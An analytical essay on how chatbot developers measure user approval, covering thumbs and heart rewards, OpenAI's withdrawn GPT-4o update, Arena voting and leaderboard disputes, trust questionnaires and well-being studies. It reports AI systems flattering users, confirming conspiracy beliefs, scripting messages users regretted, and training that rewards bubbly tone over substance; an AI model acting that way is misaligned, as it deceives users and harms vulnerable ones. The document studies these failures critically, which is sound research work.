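A developer's logs contain two numbers, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks per conversation, but these depend on three unknowns: how many users are satisfied, how often satisfied users click, and how often dissatisfied ones do. Many combinations of the three fit the same logs. Without further assumptions, Morandi and Viswanathan's statistical corrections misestimated the share of satisfied users by 22 to 33 points. With rough assumptions about how readily each group clicks, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. They think an operator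 can infer these assumptions from the feedback itself, but an operator can't tell from click counts alone whether a few dissatisfied users click often or many click rarely. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would help more.

Comparisons between two versions of a product are less vulnerable. If the same sorts of people click for the same reasons in both arms of an A/B test, the version with more thumbs-up is probably the one users like better, even if both percentages are wrong. This inference no longer holds when the new version changes why people click.

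Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, lets users attach a heart to a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Hearts are most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI, and users often add one to end a chat warmly. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to a model trained with no heart reward, a small weight on it, or a larger weight. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

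The small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. If the starting rate was about 0.1%, the larger weight raised it from roughly 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to 13. Random assignment shows that the training caused the increase, but not that the answers got better. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers gave the heart reward too much weight, the model began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

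The heart reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received from users. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to users coming back. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot will both send hearts and return, so this doesn't show that training a model to attract hearts keeps more users. Han and colleagues warn that the reward model mainly captures positive tone and shouldn't be the only basis for launch decisions. The model also gave justified refusals lower scores, and filtering the training data barely reduced this penalty.

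### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to the model's memory of users, and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed tests that involve no users. In an A/B test, the small number of people who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the staff who test each new model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. OpenAI gave more weight to its users' approval than to its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

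OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

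OpenAI's account is good evidence of what it added to the training, what its tests showed, what its testers said and when it acted, because it knew these things at first hand. OpenAI is less certain about the cause and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also says that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI could have tested how much the thumbs data contributed by training the same update without it, but it does not report doing so.

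The A/B test was also weak because it judged the model by aggregate figures. These can look good even when a small group gets much worse answers, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulations to the 2% of users who were vulnerable.

A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

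OpenAI does not say in either statement how much weight the clicks carry in training, or that it would stop using them. It argues for the signal on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

There is evidence that users' complaints contain useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they could use the feedback that people naturally give during conversations. AI judges often preferred the answers written without this feedback, even though those answers resolved fewer cases. The paper speculates that the judges missed the improvement because the feedback contained information the models lacked. A thumbs-up on a flattering reply provides much less information than a message saying that a command doesn't exist in the user's version of a program, so we can't infer much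 about thumbs-up ratings from the success of written feedback.

### Approval of conversations that may mislead

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction helps only if people eventually notice what went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from users of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Transcripts rarely reveal what a user truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion.

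| What the conversation could distort | Example | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that relatives are conspiring against the user | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Claude declares the user's partner "toxic" and says to leave | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
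| Actions | Claude scripts messages that the user sends to an ex-partner | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The frequencies, some of which come from Anthropic's summary of the research, describe 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The approval results come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and occurred in under 1% of conversations about software.

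Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the severity levels, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. But there are only four levels, so two sets of evenly spread random ratings would be that close 62.5% of the time. The broad differences between topics are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

The last column of the table partly depends on how the researchers identified distortion. For actions, the signs included regret, such as users writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted, and people who write that are likely to click thumbs-down. Someone who was glad they had sent Claude's message wouldn't count as a case. For beliefs, the signs included enthusiasm, such as "you've opened my eyes", which tends to go with a thumbs-up. The column therefore doesn't measure how people in general feel after acting on Claude's advice.

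It does show a problem with waiting for users to correct their own ratings. Someone who sends an ill-judged message may get an angry reply within the hour, but someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may never meet anything they accept as evidence against it. Most users in that group expressed continued belief, not regret, so a satisfaction survey a month later could be just as favourable.

The higher approval for potentially distorting conversations also has several possible explanations. A rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked its warmth or some practical advice in it. Users also had no alternative answer to compare, so the study can't show that they would have rated a more careful reply lower. Topic is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on advice, which did assign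 people at random, make it more plausible that validation itself raised the ratings.

Anthropic warns that people who rate conversations may not be typical, and that they tend to rate those that were especially helpful or especially bad. A change in which conversations people rate could therefore explain why potential distortion became more common in rated conversations during 2025. For example, if 300 of 10,000 rated conversations have potential distortion and 3,000 others are complaints about broken code, those 300 make up 3% of the total. If better models cut the complaints to 1,000, the same 300 make up 3.75%. The researchers consider this one of several possible explanations and don't choose between them.

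Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage such answers. They had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited them, for example by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion, and kept the 360 that most often drew a bad answer from a model instructed to give one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers applied best-of-N sampling with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

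Picking from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. So the reward model favoured them less than users' clicks would suggest, but it did little to discourage them. The test may have missed a real preference. The AI grader sometimes judged apparently equivalent answers differently, which would make any effect harder to detect, and the prompts weren't typical of real use. Choosing from 32 answers is also fairly weak optimisation, and Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that flattery can stay level at first and grow as optimisation gets stronger.

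### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Public voting sites let people compare two answers instead of rating one with a thumbs-up. The best known, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million total votes from over 700 million conversations, so most conversations there end without a vote too.

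Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to score each model, rather than each answer, and finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Ranking models by how often they win would favor those that faced weaker opponents. The formula can also rank models that have never been compared directly, through opponents they have in common. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 20-point lead about 53%.

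Voters may like long or heavily formatted answers whatever they contain. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the site's adjustment for this, which adds a term for style to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here β_A and β_B are the models' scores, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so it is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. If γ were 0.5 and the models had equal scores, an answer twice as long as the other would win 54% of votes, provided their style was otherwise the same. The adjustment includes similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

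When Arena first adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered much more than formatting. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone.

The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate than the original. A long answer may win because it shows the steps of a calculation, and the formula then counts the benefit of better content as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would need randomised trials to separate the two effects.

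### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

Developers have strong commercial reasons to do well on Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million votes on 243 models and argued that the site's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Their main complaint was that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Luck affects each score, so the highest of many is probably too high. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

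LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that these two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because choosing the higher of two scores that differ only by chance lets luck affect the ranking. The size of this effect matters most. The margins were about 20 points either way. If 27 identical models had independent errors of that size, the best score among them would be about 20 points too high on average.

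LMArena put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in after release. It also dismissed the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which private testing gained up to 100 points, because the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ. LMArena has the stronger argument on this point. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports its simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

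But private versions are not normally identical. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. More votes won't remove a real difference in how much voters like two versions. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the site helps companies find their best model, but it does so only if the version voters like best is in fact the best.

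Singh and colleagues tested this by training three small models on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the models won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. On a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena data therefore made them much better at Arena's kind of prompt but no more knowledgeable. LMArena objected that an AI judge, rather than human voters, had decided the ArenaHard comparisons. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard rankings match Arena's very closely (a correlation of 98.6%), but this might not hold for models trained on Arena data.

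The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data goes to open models, which anyone can download. LMArena accused the critics of counting only 8.8%, when the true share was 40.9%. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% as the share for fully open-source models and separately listed 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose other components may not be, for a total of 38.6%.

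A less publicised criticism is that Arena stops showing some models to voters. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from voting, most without any announcement. The prompts had also changed over time. Russian ones, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that all matches test the same thing, so a retired model keeps a score it earned on different, possibly easier prompts. In the researchers' simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

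LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It maintained that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

### Votes compared with expert judgement and facts

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It says voters reward answers that look impressive over correct ones. It also says Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard, and that this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

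A disagreement rate of 52% is about what random choices would produce if every vote had a winner. But some of the disagreement could come from responses of similar quality, since researchers comparing similar summaries agreed with one another only about 65% of the time. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in persuading AI developers that free public votes are worse than the labels it sells.

In July 2026, Arena published a much larger comparison with checkable facts, covering about 170,000 pairs of answers. Software extracted more than two million factual claims from the answers, and AI agents searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true. On the main text leaderboard, the average answer contained five claims and 87% of claims were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers.

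Models that voters liked more were only slightly more accurate, and Arena describes the two measures as largely unrelated. Nearly every company's models had done better with voters over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. When accuracy counted for more, OpenAI's and xAI's models stayed level or rose in the ranking, while Anthropic's and Google's stayed level or fell. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply.

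The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show how often individual voters picked the less accurate of two answers. If the models on the site are all fairly accurate, other qualities will decide more of the votes, and the correlation will be weak even if voters care about errors. The AI agents can also make mistakes, and they check only claims that a web search can settle. Still, the result makes it hard to justify using a high Arena rank as evidence that a model is accurate.

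Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one on accuracy and beats a false one. A model could therefore score well there by making no checkable claims, but it would lose votes. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study rated refusals far below false answers, which suggests that the loss might be large.

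Replacing the voters with AI judges would introduce a different bias. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

Votes may be better suited to training image generators, because people can see most of what they are judging. In October 2026, Arena described using five million votes, along with explicit written criteria, to train the image model FLUX.2-dev, which then rose to second place on the site's live text-to-image leaderboard. Arena's voters supplied both the training votes and the votes that determined the ranking, but whether people like a picture is a large part of what a developer wants to know.

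## Questionnaires about how people perceive AI

A vote or a thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer or conversation, so researchers have to ask people whether they trust a chatbot in general, believe it has feelings, or have become lonelier since they started using it. Questionnaires usually cover satisfaction, trust, how competent the system seems, how much of a mind it seems to have, and its effects on the person's life.

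Researchers can check a rating of accuracy against the facts, but they have no independent record of how much someone trusts ChatGPT. So they test a questionnaire indirectly, by looking at whether a person's answers are consistent with each other and whether those answers predict what the person does.

### Building a trust scale

Psychologists normally measure an attitude with several questions, called items, so that misreading one has little effect on the result. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) describes the usual steps for developing a scale on which people mark a point between two opposite descriptions. The researchers started with 33 items and used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. They kept 27 items in two groups. Eighteen measured cognitive trust, which concerns whether the system seems capable and dependable,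 and nine measured affective trust, which is more emotional.

They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of internal consistency. In its simplest form it depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r̄:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Cronbach's alpha (maximum 1) was 0.98 for cognitive trust and 0.96 for affective trust. Both values imply an average correlation of about 0.73 between items on the same scale.

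Such high values are less impressive than they look. Alpha rises with the number of items, so 18 items with an average correlation of only 0.3 would reach 0.89. Very high correlations can mean that the items repeat one another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of chatbot users, gives 0.15 to 0.50 as the recommended range for correlations between items measuring a broad concept. People who like a chatbot may also give it high marks for everything, which raises alpha even if they never thought about trust.

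Researchers can also misjudge how many attitudes a scale measures. The most common trust questionnaire in AI research dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote it for automated systems in general. Seven of its 12 items express trust and five express distrust. Its creators treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the distrust scores and average all 12. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. They found that treating trust and distrust as two separate attitudes fitted the answers better than treating them as one.

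Whether trust and distrust are scored together or separately affects the results. Someone who finds a chatbot impressive but worrying might mark 6 out of 7 on every trust item and every distrust item. With the distrust items reverse-scored, their combined score is 4.3, close to the 4 of someone who has no opinion and marks the midpoint throughout. Some of the separation between trust and distrust may come from the wording of the items, though, because people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both sets.

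Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications, researchers alter the validated questionnaires they use, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They say that researchers rarely check the altered version. Length is another problem. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) judged a 12-item trust scale valid and reliable for AI but often too long to give people repeatedly, so they also tested a short form.

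### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour, such as changing a decision to match the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that researchers need to ask whether the reliance was appropriate, since a person may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

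*Show me the evidence* (2026) measured trust and reliance in people who checked facts with an AI system's help. The correlation between stated trust and following the system's advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. If both measures follow bell curves, about 64% of people with above-average trust would show above-average reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A trust score therefore gives some information about what a group will do but is a poor guide to what an individual will do.

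People with less trust used the underlying evidence more (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low trust score can therefore accompany more careful use of a system, and a developer who tries only to raise trust might lead users to check less.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation, apparently from the same data, but describes the questionnaire as measuring "subjective reliance" instead of trust. Some items on trust scales are about whether people would depend on a system, so it isn't always clear whether the scores measure trust or reliance.

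Other studies found a weaker connection. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to an AI system, however warm or personalised it was. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, and that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.040). Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI systems shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, but relied on them heavily. They relied less on human experts, whom they trusted more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person for help.

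People's ratings of an AI system's competence can also change when its competence stays the same. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-car puzzles with help from a program that always found the shortest solution. In one version, people pressed a button to get help. In the other, help arrived automatically after they had been idle for a length of time they had chosen. Both versions used the same solver, and people did about equally well with each, but they had a better opinion of the AI when help arrived automatically.

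### What satisfaction scores can distinguish

Awan and colleagues surveyed chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks, and published the results in March 2026. Respondents rated each product they used from 1 to 5. The main comparisons come from 237 people, not all of whom answered every question.

| Product | Users who rated it | Overall satisfaction | Technical and analytical tasks | Strongest reason for using it |
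|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 4.00 | Suits their work |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.65 | Interface |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.80 | Recommendations from others |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.31 | Content policy |

Claude and ChatGPT nearly tied for the highest score, but given the number of users and the spread of their ratings, the true difference between them could be about a third of a point in either direction. That is more than the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, which scored 3.51. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.1 points would have required roughly 1,700 users of each product.

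A bigger sample wouldn't solve every problem. People rated products they had chosen and mostly still used, so the least satisfied users may be missing from the sample. Satisfaction also depends on expectations, so a better product with more demanding users can get the same score as a worse one. Awan and colleagues add that a five-point scale may make real differences look smaller.

Ratings varied far more with users' history than among the leading products. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who started with another product rated it 2.82. The researchers suggest that people judge later chatbots against their first. But some people in the second group may have disliked ChatGPT from the start and kept using it only for occasional tasks.

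An overall satisfaction score can show that a product is failing many of its users, but it is an imprecise way to rank good products. Questions about particular tasks distinguished products better. Claude's lead over Gemini on technical work, 4.00 to 3.19, was statistically significant, while none of the differences in overall satisfaction between pairs of products was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

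### AI that people don't mention

Satisfaction surveys rely on people knowing what they are rating. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 1.48 million reviews of 422 mobile apps. Although 47.4% of the apps had AI features, only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. Kraishan concludes that many people don't notice the AI in the apps they use.

The gap between those two numbers exaggerates the effect. Kraishan selected 200 apps with AI and 222 similar apps without it, so the 47.4% reflects the study's design, not how common AI is. Reviewers of apps without AI had little reason to mention it. The more relevant figure is the 23.7% of AI app reviews that mentioned AI.

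Some of the other 76.3% may have noticed the AI without mentioning it. Reviews averaged 47 words, and someone who knows that a photo app uses AI may write only that it crashes. Kraishan also searched for a list of 74 terms, which would miss a review that praised automatic captions without using any of them. There is also reason to doubt the data, since the paper describes a limit of 1,000 reviews per app but reports an average of 3,518.

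People can't report on a system they don't notice, and researchers who ask about it anyway are likely to collect non-attitudes, which are answers with no real opinion behind them. Someone who has never realised that software ranks their news feed may still rate the software's fairness as 3 out of 5. Researchers could first ask what people think the software does, to separate such answers from real opinions.

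### What people say they want and what they rate highly

Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset lets researchers directly compare what people say they want from AI with their ratings. Before talking to any models, participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these statements by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of statements, followed by being helpful and friendly, at 23%.

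People meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted every side of an argument so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts that they thought "political correctness" suppressed. The 49% may also understate how many people cared about truth, because they wrote about 40 words each and may have left out anything they took for granted.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then checked 50 of the conversations. Only 12 answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors. So people can choose a less accurate answer, but two cases are too few to estimate how often they do. The paper also doesn't report whether those two users had asked for truthfulness.

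*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 of the same participants said they valued in AI answers with how they rated actual answers. On average, they rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100. The survey did not cover length, but length had the strongest link with their ratings of actual answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for which model wrote it and for other features of the text.

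People who said they put more weight on a quality gave slightly higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. In an earlier analysis, stated priorities seemed to predict almost nothing. For example, people who cared more about facts didn't give noticeably higher ratings to answers with more "informational density". But that measure was a count of numbers and capitalised words, which is a poor test of whether an answer is factual.

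People may have been right that they wanted informative answers but used length as a sign of them, since they also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual. Someone who sincerely values truth could therefore reward a long answer that is false. Chen and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no measure of accuracy.

Specific requests were more useful than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Even so, adding this information to a model that treated everyone the same raised its accuracy in predicting choices by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. A developer who wants to know if users like long answers should probably ask about length, but shouldn't expect the reply to predict any one choice well.

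### Well-being over weeks and months

A single survey can show that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, but not whether they were lonely before they started using chatbots heavily. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps establish which came first.

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest such studies, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants answered standard questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

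On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. The differences between the assigned conditions were small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used a voice version scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on a four-point loneliness scale than those who used text, and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale.

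Adjusting for time spent weakens the comparison between voice and text chatbots. People assigned to a voice chatbot talked to it for longer, so time spent was partly a result of the assignment. Comparing voice and text users who spent the same amount of time can bring back the differences between groups that random assignment had prevented.

The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result. Dependence was also first measured after a week of use, so the baseline already included any attachment that formed in the first few days.

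Questionnaire studies can include a control group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to do an activity without AI.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two larger trials with 3,534 people in the UK. They adjusted a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior toward users. About 2,000 people each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The rest had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

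In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people grew sadder about ending the conversations over the month, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve psychological or social health. A developer who asked people only after their first conversation would have overestimated how much they would enjoy such a model over time and missed their growing attachment.

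The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and continued use was associated with less time spent with others in person and lower well-being. These indirect links were weak, and use at the start had no significant direct link with later well-being.

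The researchers suggest that chatbots displaced human company, but they measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey. People who had lost friends during the year could have turned to chatbots afterwards. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return for the follow-up, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

### Asking whether a chatbot has a mind

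In Kirk and colleagues' trials, four weeks of conversation changed people's beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious. Those who used a relationship-seeking version also saw it as relatively more like a friend than a tool. Seeing an AI as a friend is different from believing it is conscious. Some PRISM participants asked for warmth while denying that there was any feeling behind it. One wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way".

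The share of people who attribute consciousness to chatbots depends heavily on the question. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 are certain a chatbot has no experiences, 30 think there is a 10% chance that it does, and 10 think it probably does. The figure would be 40% if a survey counted everyone who allows the possibility, but probably about 10% if the only possible answers were yes and no. Asking about "AI" instead of a particular chatbot could also change the figure, because some people will think of future systems or robots from films.

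It also matters which mental state a questionnaire asks about. Fang and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot seemed to recognise and care about their negative emotions, and separately whether it seemed to share their emotions. People who thought it showed concern socialised more with other people at the end of the month, and people who thought it shared their feelings were more dependent on it. Combining the two questions into one score for "perceived mind" might have hidden both patterns. These results were exploratory, and the links were small.

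### Why people may not answer as intended

Participants often guess what a study is about and adjust their answers to fit, which psychologists call a demand effect. Kirk and colleagues asked people every week how sad they felt when conversations with the chatbot ended. Someone who hears that question four times may conclude that the researchers expect sadness. Most of the increase in reported sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it could reflect real regret, a guess about what the researchers expected, or both.

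Participants were randomly assigned and all answered the same questions, so the questions alone can't easily explain why sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. But a chatbot that talks like an affectionate friend may reveal the study's purpose. Researchers could test for this by asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about, or by telling different groups to expect different results.

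Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The students who told interviewers that they distrusted AI but relied on it anyway may have meant what they said, or they may have felt that a serious student ought to sound sceptical, especially in front of a researcher. People may also be reluctant to admit they would miss a chatbot. After a week of use, the average dependence score in Fang and colleagues' study was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. Using a chatbot for five minutes a day may create little dependence, or people may have understated it. Chat logs can show how long someone used a chatbot but not how they felt about it.

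People in different countries can also answer the same question sincerely but understand it differently, which is a failure of measurement invariance. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an earlier study of attitudes to AI in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, in which participants broadly agreed that accessibility was important. When discussing AI in education, Nigerian participants took accessibility to mean the quality of the system's output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean adapting to the individual student. If a questionnaire had asked only how important accessibility was, all three groups could have given the same score while wanting different things from the product.

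## Tests of ways to correct or replace unreliable feedback

Researchers have tried to correct unreliable feedback or do without it, but a fix for one fault often leaves the others in place. A clearer question helps when people misunderstood the old one, but not when an annotator can't tell whether a program works or a shopper won't know until next week whether the advice was good. OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o update mostly concerned how it tests models and decides on launches, rather than the feedback itself.

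### Weighting annotators by reliability

If some annotators are careful and others click at random, a developer will want to give the careful ones' votes more weight. Most comparisons have no answer key, so the developer has to work out who is careful from the votes alone. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces the classic method for this to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. Their method starts with a guess about the right answers, uses it to estimate each annotator's accuracy, then uses those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats.

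Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built this method into preference training and called the result Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Each vote on a pair of answers is for A, for B or a tie. RGPO describes an annotator by nine probabilities, one for each combination of true preference and vote, so it can represent someone who calls too many ties as well as someone who is careless. The probability that the true preference is t, given everyone's votes, is

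$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here π_t is the share of all pairs whose true preference is t, and C is the probability that annotator j gives the vote y_j when the true preference is t.

Suppose there are no ties, and A and B are equally likely to be better. Two annotators who are each right 60% of the time pick A, and one who is right 90% of the time picks B. Multiplying the probabilities of the three votes gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is better and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is better. B therefore has an 80% chance of being the better answer, although it lost the vote.

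RGPO recalculates the annotators' probabilities from these estimates and repeats the process until the numbers settle. It discards pairs whose most likely verdict is a tie. Each remaining pair gets a training weight of ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a constant and s measures agreement, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Votes by more reliable annotators count more toward s. Contested pairs still have considerable influence. If λ is 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and one on which five equally reliable annotators split three to two has a weight of 0.51.

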